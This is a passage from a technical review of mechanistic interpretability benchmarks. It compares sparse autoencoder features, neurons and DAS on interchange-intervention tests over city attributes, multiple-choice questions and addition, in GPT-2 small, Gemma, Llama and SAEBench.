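Later that year, Chaudhary and Geiger tested SAEs more fairly by choosing SAE features with the learned mask, the same method they used for neurons, instead of a probe. They also used dictionaries that other groups had released. Their model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and has 12 layers and a hidden vector of 768 numbers.

They kept only two attributes, country and continent, and only cities for which the model knew both. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five solved examples before each question, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token. The remaining 40 cities gave 1,600 swaps targeting the country and 1,600 targeting the continent. They randomly split the swaps into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

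The data is split by swap rather than by city, so the test pairs are new combinations of cities used to train the mask. Each target has 1,120 training swaps, so an average city serves 28 times as the base input and 28 times as the source input. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this split to give the SAEs the best chance of success.

The four dictionaries differ in what their training rewarded:

- Joseph Bloom's dictionary has the standard architecture and the standard loss.
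- OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token.
- The first dictionary from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is "end-to-end" (e2e). Its loss also includes the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector.
- Apollo's second dictionary (e2e+ds) adds a further penalty for changes in the residual stream of later layers, with "ds" standing for "downstream".

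Only the Apollo dictionaries learned from the model's output, so one might expect them to do best.

Chaudhary and Geiger do not report the widths of the dictionaries. A file name in the training repository for Bloom's, *mats sae training*, gives 24,576 features, 32 times the length of the hidden vector. Bloom writes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) that he used the same width at every layer so that the effect of depth would show. His L0 rises from 5 in the first dictionary to 70 in the ninth, then drops. OpenAI's repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, has several dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and Chaudhary and Geiger do not identify the one they used. The four dictionaries they compare vary in width and sparsity as well as training method, so a difference in results between two of them could come from any of these.

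### Scores at layers 1 and 5

The Apollo dictionaries exist only for layers 1, 5 and 9, and Chaudhary and Geiger give detailed results for the first two of those layers. The disentangle scores on the test swaps were:

| Features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI top-k | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
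| Bloom | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo e2e | 54 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 |

(The column headings for the two Apollo dictionaries at layer 5 appear to have changed places in the paper's main table. The assignment here follows the reconstruction losses in its appendix. The scores are so close that it makes no difference to the comparison.)

OpenAI's dictionary is the only one that performs about as well as the neurons, and Chaudhary and Geiger report that this holds across all layers. Its 2-point lead at layer 1 and 3-point deficit at layer 5 are too small to treat as real differences. Each target has only 320 test swaps, and a percentage near 50 from 320 independent trials has a standard error of about 3 points. The swaps also reuse the same 40 cities, so they are less informative than independent trials.

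None of the SAEs comes close to DAS. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, that its neurons mix the two, and that SAEs for this model struggle to improve on the neurons. They also take the top-k SAE's success as a sign that the test tracks real improvements in SAEs, since this kind reconstructs better than the standard kind at the same sparsity.

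### How good is the neuron baseline?

A tie with the neurons is informative only if the neurons did something useful. At layer 1, the country mask swapped 89 percent of the hidden vector's dimensions. It changed the country as intended in 96 percent of cases but left the continent unchanged in only 46 percent. The continent mask swapped 12 percent of the dimensions. It left the country unchanged in 97 percent of cases and changed the continent as intended in 48 percent.

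The first mask looks like a swap of the whole vector, and the second looks like no swap. Both of these trivial interventions score up to $(100 + 100s)/2$ when a share $s$ of the city pairs are on the same continent. With $s = 0.46$, that is 73, slightly above the neurons' scores of 71 and 72.

The two masks mirror each other because every swap for one target is also a swap for the other, with the cities exchanged and the complementary set of features moved. Suppose Paris is the base city, Tokyo is the source, and the target is the country. Moving the country features from Tokyo into Paris's hidden vector should make the model answer Japan for the country and Europe for the continent. Now suppose Tokyo is the base, Paris is the source, and the target is the continent. The correct answers are the same, and moving everything except the country features from Paris into Tokyo's hidden vector produces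 the same result as the first swap. The symmetry is not exact, because later tokens may already carry information from the base city, but the learned masks follow the pattern closely. DAS swapped 76 percent of its directions for the country and 21 percent for the continent. For the country, the active OpenAI features that were swapped made up 1.5 percent of the dictionary and those that stayed made up 0.6 percent, and these proportions reversed for the continent.

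So the close agreement between the country and continent columns is not independent confirmation. They are almost the same experiment run twice.

However, the share of dimensions swapped doesn't prove that the neuron mask is trivial. DAS also swapped most of its directions to change the country, yet it preserved the continent 93 percent of the time. The training loss has no penalty for selecting too many features, so the mask can select or leave out dimensions that carry neither attribute.

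The accuracies are better evidence. Interventions on the OpenAI features or the neurons to preserve or change the continent succeeded in 46 to 53 percent of cases across both layers. A same-continent share of about a half would account for all eight results. For $s$ to be 0.48, roughly 26 of the 40 cities would have to be on one continent and the rest split between two others, which is plausible for cities that GPT-2 small knows and whose names fit in one token. But if the cities were spread evenly over four continents, a trivial swap would score only 62.5, and the neurons would have a real advantage of about 10 points.

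Chaudhary and Geiger computed a baseline of this kind, an empty swap, which appears as dotted lines in their figure of scores by layer but not in their detailed tables. For the continent, the line is at $(100 + 100s)/2$, which is the score the neurons need to beat. For the country, the line is only a little above 50, because an empty swap gets the country wrong unless both cities are in the same one. Even swapping everything beats that line, so the right floor for the country at early layers is the full swap. Huang and colleagues included the full swap in their benchmark, and by the mirror argument it scores about the same as the empty swap does for the continent.

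If the neurons are at this floor, the OpenAI dictionary is too, and their tie shows only that neither set of features let the mask separate the attributes. Both would still fall short of DAS, which changes one attribute and preserves the other more than 90 percent of the time, far more often than any trivial swap does.

### How much of the deficit is lost reconstruction?

Three of the four dictionaries scored below the neurons, and some of their scores were below 50. Before blaming the features, we need to know how much of a city's information the dictionaries retained. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this separately, by running the model on reconstructed vectors without swapping anything and counting how many of its formerly correct answers survived. At layer 1, with the country as the target of the swaps:

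| Features | Country changes as intended | Continent stays put | Country answers that survive reconstruction | Continent answers that survive reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI top-k | 95% | 51% | 95% | 95% |
| Bloom | 49% | 36% | 56% | 47% |
| Apollo e2e | 84% | 24% | 67% | 35% |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 86% | 33% | 1% | 0% |

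The effect of these losses on the swaps depends on whether Chaudhary and Geiger added the reconstruction error back afterwards. They do not report this, so we have to infer it from the numbers.

If the experiment left out the reconstruction error, the model ran on a mixture of two reconstructions and could hardly have answered more questions correctly than it does on a single one. Bloom's dictionary at layer 1 preserves about half of the answers, which would cap its disentangle score at roughly 52. It scored 43 and 45, while the neurons, which have no reconstruction error, scored 71 and 72. Even with perfectly separated country and continent features, the dictionary would then have scored below the neurons.

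If they added the error back, a mask that selects nothing would leave the model unchanged and preserve the country every time. With the continent as the target, Bloom's features preserved the country in only 52 percent of cases. Poor training of the mask could explain this, since 20 passes over 1,120 swaps in batches of 16 is only 1,400 steps. But the same training schedule preserved the country in 97 percent of cases for the neurons and the OpenAI features. Restoring the error would also favour the continent target over the country target, because the best trivial mask for the continent reproduces the base vector exactly, while a full swap for the country still leaves the wrong error in place. There is no consistent difference of that kind in the scores.

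The original benchmark left the error out, and so does the code template that Huang and colleagues published for new methods. Geiger is an author of both studies, so the second may have followed the first.

The Apollo dictionaries at layer 1 do not fit this account. With e2e+ds, the model answered almost nothing correctly from the reconstruction, yet it named the source city's country after 86 percent of swaps. Two useless reconstructions are very unlikely to combine into a vector that works this well. Either the error was present for this dictionary or one of the figures is wrong. The same table contains at least one copying mistake. Its continent-side reconstruction losses for the two Apollo dictionaries at layer 1, 2,576 and 2,318, are the values the appendix lists for layer 5. The appendix lists 2,307 and 2,123 for layer 1. The Apollo results at this layer are too unreliable to draw conclusions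 from.

The estimate is cleaner at layer 5, where every dictionary preserves most of the answers. It assumes that each dictionary separates country and continent as well as the neurons do, and that reconstruction removes correct answers at random. Bloom's dictionary preserves 81 percent of answers on average, so it should score about 59. It scored 63, so lost reconstruction is enough to explain its gap to the neurons. The Apollo dictionaries preserve 80 percent (e2e) and 72 percent (e2e+ds), so they should score about 58 and 52, but both scored about 42. By this rough calculation, lost reconstruction accounts for half to two thirds of their gap to the neurons, and the rest must have another cause.

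That result is somewhat surprising, because end-to-end training did what it was meant to do. At layer 5, the Apollo dictionaries' reconstruction losses were about 2.2 to 2.5 times Bloom's, but their reconstructions preserved a similar share of country answers. Chaudhary and Geiger call this weak evidence that the end-to-end objective helps preserve the model's abilities, but they find no evidence that it helps separate the two attributes. A dictionary can do the first without the second. For example, it could preserve the model's output perfectly with a single feature per city that carries both the country and the continent, and no mask over such features could move one attribute without the other.

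### What changes with depth

All of these swaps take place at the city's token, but the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so attention layers (the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token to another) must carry information about the city forward. DAS's score stays at about 95 through the first seven layers and then declines. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute the decline to this movement of information. Once later tokens have a copy of the country, changing the original at the city token has less and less effect.

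The reconstruction tests show the same movement. The table gives the average squared reconstruction error on the country prompts and the share of country answers that survived:

| Layer | OpenAI: error | OpenAI: answers surviving | Bloom: error | Bloom: answers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 96% | 401 | 94% |
| 1 | 152 | 95% | 551 | 56% |
| 3 | 330 | 92% | 876 | 71% |
| 5 | 644 | 88% | 937 | 77% |
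| 7 | 1,219 | 79% | 4,641 | 88% |
| 9 | 2,305 | 91% | 27,878 | 67% |
| 10 | 3,297 | 97% | 532,813 | 23% |
| 11 | 4,834 | 100% | 846,887 | 100% |

The error of OpenAI's dictionary grows at every layer, partly because hidden vectors usually get longer with depth. The share of surviving answers falls until layer 7, then recovers to 97 percent at layer 10, although the error has nearly tripled. The share recovers because the city token has become less important, not because the dictionary represents cities better.

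Layer 11 is the extreme case because it is the last layer. No later layer reads the city token, so nothing inserted there can affect the answer. Bloom's reconstruction is worse at layer 11 than at any other layer, yet it leaves every answer unchanged. Every method must score the same as an empty swap there, regardless of its features. Late layers at the city token are therefore unsuitable for comparing dictionaries, and the comparison depends mostly on the results at layers 1 and 5.

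The sharp rise in error for Bloom's dictionaries after layer 6 may be due more to how the study applied them than to the dictionaries themselves. Bloom reported that the model's average prediction loss was 3.3 to 3.6 with his SAEs and 3.3 without them, which is hard to reconcile with an error in the hundreds of thousands. His figures are averages over ordinary text, so the dictionaries could still do badly on city names. But his file names show that he trained each dictionary on the vector entering a layer, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger describe swapping the vector leaving it. The vector that leaves layer 5 is the one that enters layer 6, so it needs the dictionary for layer 6. They do not report whether they made this shift. If they did not, they applied Bloom's dictionaries one layer away from the vectors the dictionaries were trained to reconstruct, and all of the dictionaries' scores would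 be too low.

OpenAI's example code loads GPT-2 small with weight recentring switched off. Recentring changes the model's hidden vectors but not its predictions, so a dictionary trained on one version's hidden vectors may reconstruct the other's badly.

The near-perfect DAS scores at layer 1 also call for some caution. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues found that the version of DAS trained on several attributes could change the country of unseen cities reasonably often only from layer 8 onwards. Its isolation score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, which they interpret as the model gradually separating the attributes. It would be odd if GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, had fully separated them after two layers.

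One likely reason for the difference is that the GPT-2 test cities were also the training cities. Huang and colleagues measured how much this can help a linear probe at layer 7 of Llama. The probe identified the country with 100 percent accuracy when only the prompt was new, but with 78 percent accuracy when the city was new. For latitude, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 18 percent. Probes and swaps are different tests, but DAS also has enough parameters to adapt to individual cities. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a full rotation of the 768-dimensional hidden vector, which has 294,528 free parameters, on 1,120 swaps among 40 cities. The neuron mask had only 768. Some of the 20-point gap between DAS and the neuron mask may therefore come from DAS fitting those 40 cities, and testing on unseen cities would probably narrow it.

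## Tests against hypothesised algorithms in larger models

Chaudhary and Geiger tested one small model on two attributes of 40 cities. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues published a broader comparison of the same kind in MIB, the benchmark that contains the four-variable algorithm for city questions. One track of MIB concerns circuits, the parts of a network that matter for a task, and the other concerns causal variables. The causal-variable track covers multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and city attributes, and its SAE tests use Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

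Each task has a short hypothesised algorithm, with one or more of its variables chosen for testing. A method must supply a map from the hidden vector to a list of features, a map back, and the set of features that carries the variable. For neurons, both maps leave the vector unchanged. For DAS and principal components, they rotate the vector, and for an SAE, they are the encoder and the decoder. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy.

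The formal definition requires the second map to undo the first exactly. An SAE meets this requirement only if the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back after decoding. With the error added back, the doubts about lost reconstruction in the GPT-2 study do not arise.

### Multiple choice

Each prompt in the multiple-choice task (MCQA) includes the information needed to answer it. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about the color of a box, and the choices gray, black, white and brown, labelled A to D. The hypothesised algorithm first computes the position of the correct choice, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position, D. Its two variables are the position and the answer letter.

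The source prompts move the right choice to another position, change the letters that label the choices, or do both. For the box example, the algorithm makes these predictions:

| Source prompt | Answer to the source prompt | Answer after swapping the position | Answer after swapping the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown is second, letters still A to D | B | B | B |
| Brown is fourth, letters now K, R, T, W | W | D | W |
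| Brown is second, letters now K, R, T, W | R | B | R |

When the source changes only the position, swapping either variable should produce B, so the test cannot tell them apart. When the source changes both the position and the letter, swapping the position should still produce B, although the correct answers to the two prompts are D and R. The model answers B only if it has a representation of the position that it has not yet turned into a letter.

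A swap with no effect leaves the answer at D, and a swap that copies the source's finished answer gives B, W and R. Each swap is right for the position in one row of three, so both score 33 on the position if the three kinds of source count equally. Copying the finished answer is right for the letter in every row. A high score on the letter therefore shows that a method can transfer information, but not that it can isolate any.

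Mueller and colleagues apply the same algorithm to grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The model must use outside knowledge to find the right choice, but it still has to convert that choice's position into a letter.

### Addition and city attributes

The arithmetic task uses prompts such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". The hypothesised algorithm adds the units digits, records whether their sum reaches 10, and adds that carry to the tens digits. For example, the base prompt could be 13 + 25, which makes 38 with no carry, and the source prompt 17 + 25, which makes 42 with a carry. If the source carry replaces the base carry, the algorithm computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the tens and keeps 8 for the units, so the model should answer 48, which is not the answer to either prompt. If both sums carry, or neither does, the swap should leave the base answer unchanged.

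Adding two units digits produces a carry in 45 of the 100 possible combinations. Two random sums therefore agree on the carry about half the time, so a swap with no effect would score about 50. All methods' scores on Gemma are below 45, so the source prompts probably include more pairs with different carries than chance would give.

The city task uses data from RAVEL to test three variables: country, continent and language. The source prompt is about a different city from the base prompt. Only half of the base prompts ask for the attribute being changed, so a swap with no effect scores at least 50. MIB has 100,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for this task. For MCQA, it has only 110 training examples, plus 50 examples in each of the public and private test sets.

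MIB also has an algorithm for indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Mueller and colleagues did not run SAEs on that task or on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a third model they tested on multiple choice.

### The dictionaries

The SAEs for Gemma come from Gemma Scope, and those for Llama from Llama Scope, a similar open collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues do not give the widths in their account of the causal-variable track, but the narrowest residual-stream dictionaries in the two collections have 16,384 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama, about seven and eight times the length of the models' hidden vectors. The mask therefore selected from at least that many features.

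Both collections use a JumpReLU activation, which sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above it. Neither was trained with the L1 penalty that makes the activations of a standard SAE slightly too small. A swap can therefore transfer an active feature's full value, although anything below the threshold still ends up in the reconstruction error.

### Scores

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the baseline scores for MCQA, addition and RAVEL. Each score is an average over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. All the masks are learned binary masks, and the swap in the last column replaces the whole hidden vector.

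| Variable | Model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer letter | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Position | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
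| Position | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Carry | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
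| Country | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

Averaged over layers, the SAE features score lower than the neurons in all twelve rows where both have a score. The deficit is 1 to 4 points for city attributes, 1 and 9 points for the carry, and 6 to 12 points for MCQA. The SAE features also score lower in the four comparisons on ARC, and including these widens the range for multiple choice to 6 to 14 points. These sixteen results are not independent, since they come from only two models and two collections of dictionaries, but they show little or no sign that the SAE features improve on the model's own neurons.

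Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs fail to provide a better unit of analysis than neurons, except for the continent variable in Gemma. There, SAE features score 72 and neurons 71, and only at the best layer. Their table also shows one-point leads for SAE features on the language and carry variables in Gemma. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 1.4 points for a score of 72 and 1.6 points for a score of 44, so none of these leads is good evidence that SAE features are better.

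The same summary lists masks over principal components, alongside masks over neurons, as strong methods. The layer averages do not support ranking principal components above SAE features, which score 1 to 3 points higher on all six city comparisons and 5 to 16 points higher on three of the four MCQA comparisons. At the best layer, however, principal components are ahead on the MCQA position, by 16 points in Gemma and 9 points in Llama. SAE features are therefore somewhat better than principal components for city attributes, while the ranking on MCQA depends on whether one uses the layer average or the best layer.

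### What the city scores are worth

The continent accuracy of 64 is only 1.5 points above the 62.5 that a swap with no effect would score if the cities were spread evenly over four continents.

As in GPT-2 small, a swap at the city token in a late enough layer changes nothing, so it gets the trivial score. The full-vector column reports the score at the best layer, so if Mueller and colleagues tested such a layer, the trivial score cannot be higher than the figure in that column. Those figures are 62 for the continent on both models, 57 and 53 for the country, and 56 and 57 for the language.

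The SAE features beat this floor by 10 points for the continent on both models. For the country and the language, even their best layers score between 1 point below the floor and 4 points above it. The neurons beat the floor on the two models by 9 and 18 points for the continent, 8 and 6 for the country, and 2 and 7 for the language. In GPT-2 small, the neurons may have been at the floor, so a tie with them meant little. In these larger models, the neuron mask separates the attributes to some extent, but the SAE features mostly don't, except for the continent.

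All the baseline methods score lower on the country than on the continent, including DAS, which averages 57 and 58 on the country. One possible reason, raised earlier, is that later layers derive the continent and the language from the country, so even a correct swap would count as an error. But this can explain only part of the low scores, because a later method does considerably better on the country.

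### Averages and best layers

Averaging over layers shrinks the differences between methods because it includes layers where the variable is absent from the tested tokens, and no method can succeed there. If the variable is present at a third of the layers and one method scores 30 points higher at those, its average lead is 10 points.

Averaging over layers can hide large differences. For the position variable in Gemma, SAE features average 51 and principal components 52, but at the best layer they reach 65 and 81. On the same variable, SAE features trail neurons by 12 points on average and by 19 at the best layer. For the country variable in Gemma, they trail neurons by 4 points on average and by 9 at the best layer. Across the twelve comparisons, SAE features at their best layer lead by 1 point three times and trail by 1 to 19 points the other nine times.

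Reporting the best layer's score also introduces an upward bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to come from a layer that scored high partly by chance. Each MCQA test set has 50 prompts, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points if each prompt appears once, and about 2.4 points if each appears with all three kinds of source. The bias affects every method, so it matters less for the gaps between methods than for the scores themselves, but it is another reason not to draw conclusions from a gap of one or two points at the best layer.

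The average and best-layer scores together also give some information about where the variables are. DAS scores 95 on average and 97 at the best layer for Gemma's answer letter, so it can fail at few layers, if any. The letter must therefore be available somewhere at almost every depth. This makes sense because the prompt contains the letter at its own token in the list of choices, and by the last layer the letter has to be at the final token, where the model produces its answer. MIB allows interventions at different tokens, so a method can follow the letter.

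The position is more transient, because the model can represent it only after finding the right choice in the list and stops using it once it has looked up the letter. The scores fit this description. In Gemma, DAS scores 77 on average and 93 at its best layer. Swapping the whole vector scores 44 on average, not far above the trivial 33, but 77 at its best layer. It can score that high only at a layer where the vector carries the position but not yet the letter. A high score at such a layer, like a high score on the letter, requires little isolation, because the model already represents the two variables at different depths.

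At those layers, a mask should easily learn to swap everything. But the SAE features scored 65 on the position in Gemma, 12 points below the full vector, and 90 on the letter, 10 points below it. Swapping every SAE feature does not reproduce the full swap, because the base prompt's reconstruction error stays in place. Either the reconstruction error contains some of the information about the position and the letter, or the mask failed to select features that carry it.

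### How the masks were trained

The MCQA training set had 110 examples, so the masks received only about 40 gradient steps. The short training affects SAE features more than neurons, because prompts on which a feature is inactive do not help train its mask, as with the Mongolia feature in the earlier example.

A shortage of training data could explain these results, though they do not prove it. In the layer averages, SAE features trail neurons by at most 4 points on RAVEL, where the mask was trained for one pass over a much larger training set, and by 6 to 12 points on MCQA. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the dictionaries may represent the position in a list less well than facts about a city. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained on general text, where lettered lists of choices are presumably rare. A run on MCQA with several thousand training prompts would help separate these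 explanations.

Short training can also lower the scores of neuron masks. A mask that selects every neuron reproduces the full swap, so a well-trained neuron mask should not do much worse than the full vector. For Qwen's answer letter, the neuron mask reached 94 at its best layer, compared with 99 for the full vector and only 76 for the principal components. With only 110 training examples, the principal components may not span the whole hidden vector, which would explain part of their shortfall. DAS fits thousands of parameters to the same examples and still averages 86 or more on the letter in all three models, so a small training set does not by itself prevent a method from finding the variables.

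MIB also trained the masks without a sparsity penalty, so they could select as many features as helped, and the score does not depend on that number. This setting is generous to SAEs, because a set of several thousand features that changes the continent variable counts as much as a set of five. The main attraction of an SAE is that a person might read the few features that carry a variable and understand them, and MIB doesn't test whether the selected set is small enough for that. Even without any limit on the number of features, the masks did not find sets that match the neurons' score.

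DAS requires choosing the size of its subspace in advance, and Mueller and colleagues used different sizes for different variables. A subspace that is too small misses part of the variable, and one that is too large includes other information. The choice of size can therefore raise or lower DAS's score. A poorly chosen size may be one reason DAS does worse than the masks on the carry in Gemma at the best layer (35 against 43 and 44).

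### The carry

The carry is the only variable that no method clearly finds in Gemma. DAS scores 35 at its best layer, the same as swapping the whole vector. The masks over neurons, principal components and SAE features score 43 or 44. A dictionary with a perfect carry feature would have scored near 100 here, but only if the model had a carry variable.

Training does not require a language model to add numbers with the algorithm that children learn in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead. Such a model might estimate the size of the sum and separately work out its last digit, without a yes-or-no variable for the carry. Replacing parts of its hidden vector for 13 + 25 with those from 17 + 25 would then rarely change the answer from 38 to 48, however good the features were.

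The low scores in Gemma are therefore mainly evidence about the hypothesis, and the tie between SAE features and neurons is almost no evidence about the dictionary. The scores could also be low because the search used the wrong tokens or because the model spreads the carry over several tokens. The hypothesis does better in Llama. DAS scores 65 at the best layer, 20 points more than the full vector, so some subspace has roughly the effect of a carry on many prompts. At that layer, SAE features score 55 and neurons 58. The gap is wider when averaged over layers, at 38 for SAE features and 47 for neurons, and this is the only arithmetic result that counts against the SAE.

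### Extensions of DAS in the 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues received submissions to the causal-variable track from one team, Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues, who entered two extensions of DAS. Nobody submitted an SAE, so the competition produced no new measurement of SAE features, but it changed the standard they have to meet.

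Both extensions alter the step in which DAS mixes the features of the base and the source. The more elaborate version passes the features through a small network, which multiplies them by a learned matrix, applies a smooth non-linear function called GeLU, multiplies by another learned matrix and squashes the result with the tanh function. The simpler version, which the team calls orthogonal, uses only the tanh. Their scores on Llama 3.1 8B, again as layer average and best layer, were:

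| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh only | DAS with small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |

The layer averages for city attributes rise by 8 to 12 points, and the best-layer score for the country rises by 15. DAS was evidently well below the best achievable score on this task. The best SAE score for the country in Llama is 57, which is now 22 points below the best supervised method instead of 7. The new scores also weaken the explanation that the model cannot change the country without changing the continent and the language, because after most of these swaps only the country changes.

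Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant across tasks and models. The gains are clear for city attributes, but on multiple choice, including with Qwen, they are between 0 and 4 points on test sets of 50 prompts. On the carry, the tanh version scored 53 and plain DAS scored 54. More flexible training helped where the variable was probably present, but not on the carry, the variable whose existence is most in doubt. This is what one would expect if the hypothesised algorithm, rather than the search, limits the score on the carry.

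However, Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map can locate practically any variable, including one that the model does not have. They base this on *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), in which Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In the paper's experiments, such maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on indirect object identification with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

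The addition example shows how this can happen. Suppose every prompt has a different hidden vector and we can use any map. Our map translates each hidden vector into two items, the carry and a label for everything else about the prompt. To swap the carry from 17 + 25 into 13 + 25, we combine "carry" with the label for 13 + 25. No real prompt has this combination, so we can map it back to any hidden vector, and we choose the one the model has for 20 + 28. The model answers 48, as the algorithm predicts. The test finds a "carry variable" in the model even though the calculation that links the carry to the answer took place in our map.

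DAS avoids this by allowing only rotations, which cannot store such a table. A mask over SAE features gives the labels even less influence. The SAE's encoder is non-linear, but it is trained without the labels, which determine only whether the mask includes each feature. A high score for SAE features would therefore be harder to attribute to the search than a high score for a non-linear extension of DAS. So far, SAE features have scored high only on the answer letter.

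The warning may not apply to the two submissions. Arad and colleagues note that the small network operates only during training. If the swap at test time is linear, the submitted maps are no more expressive than DAS, and the gains mean that the usual DAS training missed better subspaces. If the swap still includes the non-linear step, some of the gain could come from the map. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to settle whether the learned features are in the model. Given what Sutter and colleagues found, a natural control is to repeat the training on a randomly initialised network, where a sound method should fail.

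### A different unsupervised dictionary

The organisers kept the MIB leaderboard open after the competition, and researchers still use the benchmark's tasks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests mixture of factor analysers (MFA) on MCQA and RAVEL. Like an SAE, MFA learns from hidden vectors without labels. An SAE describes every vector with one large set of directions, while MFA divides the space into regions and describes each region by its centre and a few directions in which its vectors vary. As with SAEs, a learned binary mask selects among the method's components.

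The paper claims a consistent improvement over the unsupervised baselines. If that holds up, the mask is not the only thing that has limited SAE features' scores, since another dictionary does better with the same kind of mask on the same tasks. The comparison with supervised methods is less certain, because the paper claims in one place that MFA surpasses them and in another that it is often competitive with them. The scores also come from MIB's validation split, which is meant for tuning methods, so they may be somewhat higher than test-set scores would be.

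## Dictionary size, sparsity and training method

SAE features may have done worse than neurons in the GPT-2 and MIB tests because the dictionaries used were too small or too sparse. In that case, the results would be weak evidence about SAEs in general. To find out, researchers have to vary the dictionary while keeping the test the same.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The seven kinds of SAE include the standard ReLU kind with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, top-k and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have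 more active features than others.

SAEBench has eight metrics, whose reliability *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits. Only the RAVEL score uses interchange interventions.

### How SAEBench computes its RAVEL score

The score covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. For each attribute, they train a binary mask over the SAE features, as Chaudhary and Geiger did. The 7,000 training examples include equal numbers of cause and isolation examples. They swap the selected features at the last token of the entity's name. The final score is the usual average of the cause and isolation scores on 3,000 test examples.

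They leave out the reconstruction error, because adding it back lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentangle score by about 2 points. Better reconstruction therefore raises the score, as does better separation of features.

For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a DAS rotation and a mask together, which scored 87 out of 100. They do not report whether the two entities in a pair always differ in the targeted attribute. If some pairs share the attribute, a swap with no effect would pass most of the gender tests, because nearly all Nobel laureates are men.

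### More active features, higher scores

Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores rise with L0 and keep rising above 400, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. They give these results only as charts, but Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, give numbers for the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows disentangle scores for five of the seven widths, with each dictionary's L0 in brackets:

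| Width | L0 near 20 | L0 near 40 | L0 near 70 | L0 of 107–176 | Highest L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 59.9 (22) | 66.4 (41) | 69.6 (82) | 72.1 (176) | 74.9 (445) |
| 65k | 64.7 (21) | 67.7 (38) | 70.4 (72) | 73.5 (141) | 74.9 (297) |
| 131k | 64.1 (20) | 68.3 (36) | 70.8 (67) | 72.7 (129) | 74.9 (264) |
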